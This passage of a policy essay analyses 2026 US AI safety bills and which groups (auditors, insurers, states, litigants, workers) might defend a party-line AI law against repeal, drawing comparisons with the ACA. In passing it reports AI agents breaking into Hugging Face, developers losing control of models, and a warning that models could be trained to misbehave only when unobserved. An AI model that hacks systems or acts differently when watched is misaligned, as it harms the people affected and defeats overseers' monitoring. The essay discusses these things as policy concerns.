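| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Puts CAISI into statute, sets duties for frontier developers | Overridden for three years |
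| FRONTIER Act (July) | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Outside audits, incident reports, emergency suspension | New laws on the same subjects overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Trahan, no Republican | Independent evaluation, power to block dangerous models, no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, liability, limits on the pace of development | Stronger laws stand |
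| MONITOR Act (December) | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Government approval before any advanced model is released | Stronger laws stand |

The Republican behind the SAFE AI Act is Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, she said companies should have to show "they've done their homework" and that Utah should be able to set its own safeguards. Most of the bill's measures would not start until 18 months after passage. That is shorter than the ACA's wait of almost four years, but Hashim and colleagues consider it very long given how fast AI is advancing.

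As the bills stopped overriding state laws, fewer Republicans sponsored them. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not signed on to the revised version. This may mean that Republicans would support the bills only if they overrode state laws, and that the parties disagree more about who should regulate AI than about whether to regulate it. But the bills also became stricter over the same months, and Democrats won an election, so Republicans may have had other reasons not to sponsor them.

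### How partisan the issue is now

AI safety is less partisan than health reform was in 2010, and the disagreements within each party are large. Among Republicans, Cruz and the technology investors close to Trump disagree with populists such as Hawley, who in September joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee in charge of technology, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect Democrats to divide as well, because the Democrats who won in November are so varied. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders, wanting to protect their own jurisdictions, have already lobbied against a special AI committee.

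Early friendly talk is weak evidence about final votes, though. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, but health reform won one Republican vote in committee in 2009 and none on the floor.

For now, Democrats could not pass a federal AI law alone even if they agreed on one. According to Lau and colleagues, later counts gave them 56 senators and at least 259 House members in the new Congress. They would need four Republican senators to reach sixty votes, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and, by that count, 31 House Republicans. Unless Trump agrees to sign one, a party-line AI safety law has to wait until at least January 2029. States could act much sooner, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and can pass AI laws there without Republican votes.

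## Who would defend an AI safety law passed by one party

A party that must wait until 2029 to pass an AI safety law has time to plan who will defend it afterwards. The ACA's defenders were mostly people, companies and states that would have lost insurance or money if it were repealed. An AI safety law would mainly place duties on a few developers, so its sponsors would have to look harder for people whom repeal would hurt.

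### What corresponds to the ACA's protections

| What protected the ACA | Nearest equivalent in an AI safety law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with something to lose at once | People with a claim against a developer, and employees whom the law protects from dismissal | Few people at any one time |
| Firms with revenue at stake | Auditors, and perhaps insurers later | Small industries with few customers |
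| States with federal money | Grants for state enforcement | Tiny compared with Medicaid |
| Formula funding | A fee on developers, set in the law | A simple majority could cut it |
| Opponents without a replacement | Very little | Opponents can return to voluntary commitments |

The last row may show the most serious gap. Republicans struggled to repeal the ACA in 2017 because doing so would have left millions of people uninsured unless Congress replaced the law. Repealing an AI safety law would cause no such immediate disruption. Opponents could also offer the White House accord as a substitute, since companies have already agreed under it to hire outside auditors.

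The Senate's sixty-vote rule might protect the law better than any of these defenders, but only if the party that passed it held sixty seats. A party with fewer seats would have to weaken the filibuster, or rewrite the law's rules as taxes and grants that fit reconciliation. In either case the other party could later repeal the law with a simple majority.

Funding is a weak point in the bills so far. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have created an under secretary of commerce to run its system of audits and incident reports, but gave that official no money, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. The preceding draft did better. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal AI testing centre, plus the power to charge fees. Congress would still have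 had to appropriate the $100 million, so a permanent fee that the regulator could spend without a yearly vote would be safer.

Secure funding would not make the inspectors independent of the president. The testing centre, now called CAISSI, is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office. The Canary Institute adds that the Supreme Court had recently ended the legal protections that kept presidents from dismissing agency officials at will.

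### Auditors, developers and insurers

Repeal would hurt auditors most directly, because their guaranteed business would end as soon as it took effect. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would require a yearly audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess them continuously. The Canary Institute estimates that about five companies meet the higher thresholds.

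But the auditing industry is very small. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote such audits. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to pay 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. By comparison, hospitals in 2017 expected repeal of the ACA to cost them at least $165 billion. Large accounting firms might enter the market and would be stronger allies, though they would still earn most of their money from other work.

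Auditors might also keep many of their clients after repeal. The Decoder suggests that business customers and insurers could demand audits even if the government did not. An auditor who expected this would have less reason to lobby against repeal.

Auditors also have reasons to prefer some laws to others. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, praising the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions". Private auditors would have less to gain from the SAFE AI Act, which would have government staff test the models. Some evaluators are politically vulnerable. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

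Developers that already comply have some reason to defend the law, because they have paid for staff and procedures, and repeal would let their rivals avoid the same expense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that Brundage co-wrote, argues that careful developers bear higher costs while careless ones can make similar claims about safety. Credible audits would let customers tell careful developers from careless ones. A careful company could keep paying for audits after repeal, but it could no longer count on its competitors having to pay for them.

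Some people inside these companies do want government action. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort on pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. But a company that favours regulation may still prefer a law that suits it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. If Congress threatened to repeal a strict law, a developer might offer a draft like this as a compromise instead of defending the law.

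At first, insurers would lose little if an AI safety law were repealed. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some exclude AI-related harm from their policies because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. According to the paper, audits would provide the data insurers need to cover developers and the businesses that build on their models. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, is among AVERI's donors. If the market for AI insurance grew, repeal would deprive insurers of some data and perhaps customers. But that growth could take years, whereas health insurers had paying customers as soon as the ACA's marketplaces opened. AI insurers might also want Congress to limit how much victims can claim, so they would not necessarily defend every part of the law.

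### People who could sue, and workers

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Businesses would probably be the first to sue under it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company in that position would have lawyers and a clear reason to oppose repeal. Law firms that bring such cases would also have a clear reason to oppose it.

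This would still be a small group. Millions of people benefit from subsidised insurance every month, but few people think about a right to sue until they have been harmed. People who already had a claim might not fight repeal either, because repealing a law does not normally cancel existing claims unless Congress says so.

A right to sue would also help the law, because private people can use it when the government refuses to enforce the rules. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends the AI Whistleblower Protection Act for this reason. Under that bill, employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if it did not decide within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a poor decision, but it could not ignore the complaint indefinitely.

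If an AI safety law protected whistleblowers, repeal would immediately take that protection away from employees who had reported a danger. AI developers' staff could be unusually effective defenders of a law because they understand the technology and are hard for their employers to replace. However, the FRONTIER Act left out the whistleblower protections that were in the earlier draft.

Many of these employees are also about to become rich as their companies go public. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects them to put a lot of money into politics, but warns that spending through a few groups provokes opponents to spend too. Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety rules, lost a New York primary in which one group spent heavily to elect him and another spent heavily to stop him. But in the November elections, Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, safety groups did very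 well, while an industry group lost the only competitive race it entered.

Other workers have different priorities. The AFL-CIO (2025), whose unions represent nearly 15 million people, urged House members not to let the annual defence bill override state AI laws, so that states would remain free to protect workers. An audit of whether a model could help someone build a weapon doesn't protect an employee whose boss uses AI to monitor or replace staff. Leicht thinks most unions, child-safety groups and populists would never give up state laws in return for narrow safety rules. These groups would lose little if an audit law were repealed, and they might welcome its repeal if it had overridden state protections.

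### States

Whether states defended the law would depend largely on whether it overrode their own. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Its sponsors' summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, so those three states would have gained power from a full repeal.

Developers would want to keep the law's ban on state rules. They could press Congress to repeal only the federal duties, so that neither the states nor the federal government regulated them. A court could also cause this by accident if it struck down the duties. The Canary Institute points out that the bill had no severability clause or other wording that tied the ban to the duties, so the ban could survive without them.

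The three bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws alone, which removes a reason for states to seek repeal. To have a reason to oppose repeal, states would need to gain something from the law. The July bill offered state attorneys general access to incident reports and the power to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of technical experts to help them, because most attorneys general lack staff who can assess AI products. Attorneys general from both parties could come to rely on that help. But Asterisk expects Republicans in Congress to resist funding it, since many distrust measures that help regulators bring more cases.

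### Residents who oppose data centres

People who object to local data centres have had more success at the polls than any other group discussed here. In November 2026 voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 places, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the journalist Casey Newton. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate halt to new data centres.

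However, these voters want a different law. Someone worried about noise or electricity bills loses nothing if Congress ends safety audits. Newton also notes that AI companies can respond to a ban on data centres by building in another state or country, so a successful campaign against them may not affect the models. Sponsors could attract these voters by adding construction limits to a safety law. The voters would then have a reason to defend those limits but no particular reason to defend the audits, and the law would gain opponents who wanted the construction.

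### One bill in two versions

The following example is only an illustration. The bill is imaginary, and the reactions are guesses based on the interests described above.

Suppose one party passes the bill in 2029, and the other wins unified control in the 2032 election and tries to repeal it. The first version of the bill requires yearly outside audits and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act would have, but leaves stronger state laws in force.

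The second version adds government inspectors inside the largest companies, paid for by a fee that raises $100 million a year. It lets people and businesses sue a developer whose model harms them, and gives each state $5 million a year to hire staff who can investigate AI.

| Group | Day of repeal, first version | Day of repeal, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Object, because they lose guaranteed clients | Object, but less if inspectors have taken some of their work |
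| Developers that comply | Mostly silent, though a few object to helping careless rivals | Mostly support repeal, to escape lawsuits |
| Insurers | Mostly silent | Object if they sell cover against the new lawsuits |
| People and businesses that AI has harmed | Few object, because the law gave them no claim | Object, along with their lawyers |
| Developers' safety staff and AI safety groups | Object | Object |
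| State attorneys general | Mostly silent, because their own laws remain | Object to losing the grants, including some from the party seeking repeal |
| Unions | Mostly silent | Mostly silent, unless workers have used the right to sue |
| Residents near data centres | Silent | Silent |
| Government inspectors | None exist | Lose their jobs, but work for the government that is dismissing them |

The fee would be a light burden. If five companies shared it equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. Each would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in that time, so the fee would equal at most 0.6 percent of that spending. Lawsuits could cost them far more, so the right to sue would probably be their main reason to want repeal.

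The grants are also small. The government expected the original Medicaid expansion to bring states about $100 billion a year, or roughly $2 billion each. A $5 million grant is 1/400 of that. It might pay for twenty specialists in an attorney general's office. They would certainly object to losing it, but few senators would defy their party over $5 million. Model Cities failed to win defenders partly because it spread its money this thinly.

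The second version would have more defenders, some of them in states governed by the party seeking repeal, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to fight the law. The new money would be easy to take away, because a Senate majority could probably cut the fee and end the grants through reconciliation, while repealing the audits or the right to sue would normally take sixty votes. If opponents cut the money first, the states would have nothing to defend, and the audits would have few more supporters than in the first version.

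Of the three additions, the right to sue looks the most useful. Opponents probably could not remove it in a budget bill, and it would keep working under a hostile president. But developers would fight it hard before the bill passed, so the sponsors might lose votes they need.

### Whether people can see a disaster that did not happen

The public would gain the most from an AI safety law that prevented a catastrophe, but would have trouble seeing what it had gained. This is the main reason to doubt that such a law would develop defenders as the ACA did. People know when they they have gained insurance, but nobody can point to an AI disaster that an audit prevented. Years without a disaster might even persuade people that the law was never needed.

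One reply is that smaller incidents make the danger visible. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI, a coalition told Senate leaders that the recent "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" required a strong response. Representative Don Beyer also cited recent incidents when he helped introduce the SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. A reporting law could keep such incidents visible. The FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report losing control of a model even if no harm followed.

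Incidents are a less reliable way to keep a law in force. The bill's reports would have gone to the government confidentially, so the public might not have heard of them. A serious accident could also make people think the law had failed. Even after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Congress did not restore the stricter rule it had dropped five years earlier. And if reported incidents became rare, it would be hard to tell why. The Canary Institute warns that developers might train models to misbehave only when nobody is watching, which would reduce reports just as real improvement would.

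A second reply is that the ACA's rules on pre-existing conditions also prevent a harm, and they won defenders even among Republican candidates. But people with diabetes knew they had it and could easily imagine an insurer refusing to cover them. Few people have a comparable reason to think an AI disaster would affect them in particular.

Some safety bodies have lasted without a large public following. The Canary Institute compares one of them, the National Transportation Safety Board, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was modelled on it. Congress wrote the transport board into law, and it has investigated plane crashes and other transport accidents for about sixty years under governments from both parties. The cyber board, which rested on an executive order, began in 2022, and the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation.

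That comparison supports putting AI rules in a statute, but it makes them look somewhat more durable than they would be. The transport board investigates and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules, so it gives airlines less reason to fight it than a regulator that could block products would give AI developers.

### Defenders who want a weaker law

Some groups that could protect an AI safety law would profit from making it less strict. Political scientists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry's influence produces policy that harms the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about this danger in AI. Fifteen said that companies shape which problems policymakers consider and how they think about those problems. The experts worried most about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much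 weight on some goals.

If a developer chooses and pays its own private auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and both would want to keep a law that required easy audits. Wei and colleagues recommend funding auditors independently of the industry. The FRONTIER Act did less, requiring Congress's own auditors to report each year on whether the private auditors remained independent.

The ACA's allies also received concessions in return for their support, such as the promise to drug makers that Medicare would not negotiate drug prices. But the law would have had a harder time passing without the industry's support, and it still gave millions of people insurance.

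A similar bargain would be more dangerous in an AI safety law, because an overpriced drug still treats patients, while an audit that misses a dangerous model gives people false confidence. Sponsors could reduce the risk by relying on defenders who gain from strict enforcement, such as people with a right to sue and states that keep their own laws. Inspectors paid from a compulsory fee would also be safer than auditors whom a company can replace, since the developer would owe the fee whatever the inspectors found.

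### How long the law would have to last

Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 but might not use it against every AI bill. The day after the midterms, Hashim expected a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, and thought Trump might sign it as the public grew more worried and companies softened their opposition. If only four or so Republican senators voted for it, the law would have about as little Republican support in Congress as Dodd–Frank did. But a Republican president would have signed it, which could make it harder for Republicans to campaign against it later.

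If sponsors have to wait until 2029, they will have less time to win defenders than the ACA's sponsors had. Suppose a president signs the law in March 2029 and most of it takes effect 18 months later, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. Those provisions would have been in effect for 28 months when an opposing party could first take unified control, in January 2033. The ACA's main benefits had been in effect for three years when Republicans took over in January 2017, and even then the law survived narrowly. An AI safety law that took effect as soon as it was signed would have almost four years to win defenders.

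Future defenders could matter less if AI progresses quickly. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that careful forecasts put much of the chance of decisive AI progress in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033. If that is right, a law might do most of its good within one term, while a president who supports it could veto any repeal. Sponsors would then have more reason to make the law strict and quick to take effect than to offer concessions to win future defenders. An 18-month delay would use up more than a third of the term.

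The most dangerous systems could arrive earlier or later than forecast. If they arrive before 2029, a party-line law will come too late, and even a weaker law passed in 2027 would be more useful. If they arrive in the late 2030s, the law will need to survive at least one hostile government. It will also need updating, because rules written for the models of 2029 may not suit later ones. The ACA's history suggests that a party-line law is hard to correct once its sponsors lose power.

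Letting officials update the rules would help, but it would also let a hostile administration weaken them. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed the under secretary to raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. An official who disliked the law could have exempted some companies without asking Congress.

### For and against acting with one party

Supporters of party-line action can argue that agreement between the parties requires too many concessions. The Senate draft that Stan described paired the power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. Compromise also does not guarantee support. The Washington Examiner reported that the bipartisan draft of June 2026 drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour. Hashim argues that the Democrats' large majorities reduce their need to compromise.

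Waiting for agreement can also mean that no law passes. Newton points to social media, which Congress did not meaningfully regulate despite years of concern after the 2016 election, leaving judges and juries to set limits. The ACA supports this argument, because its sponsors spent a long time seeking Republican votes and got none on the final bill.

The argument against one party passing a law alone is that it could turn the other party against AI safety for many years. A June 2026 poll cited in the post on the 2028 primaries found almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans on AI risk. Opinion of the ACA was as divided by party in 2025 as in 2010, and an AI law passed the same way might divide voters who now mostly agree. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, even though the order required little of most companies. Leicht therefore wants groups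 that can make the case for safety to every part of both parties, because a divided government can pass a law only if members of each party can explain it to their own voters.

The choice between a party-line law and a bipartisan one depends partly on how much stricter the party-line law would be. If both parties could agree only on the audits that companies have already promised under the accord, a bipartisan law would not be very useful even if it lasted. If they could agree on compulsory audits and leave states free to go further, the extra strictness of a party-line law might not justify the greater risk of repeal.

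Some opposition would also have causes other than party conflict. Developers would resist liability and limits on their models no matter who voted for the law, and some Republicans would side with them out of distrust of regulation. A few Republican votes for the law would not remove those reasons, but they would make it harder to describe the law as one party's project. They would also leave some members of the other party with a record to defend, as the failed attempt to repeal Taft–Hartley in 1949 showed.

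A strict bill can attract some Republican support. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three December bills, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Democrats could seek more Republican votes for it in 2027 at little risk, provided they did not accept a ban on state laws in exchange. If that failed, they could still pass a law on their own in 2029, as long as they won the presidency, held Congress and found a way past the filibuster.
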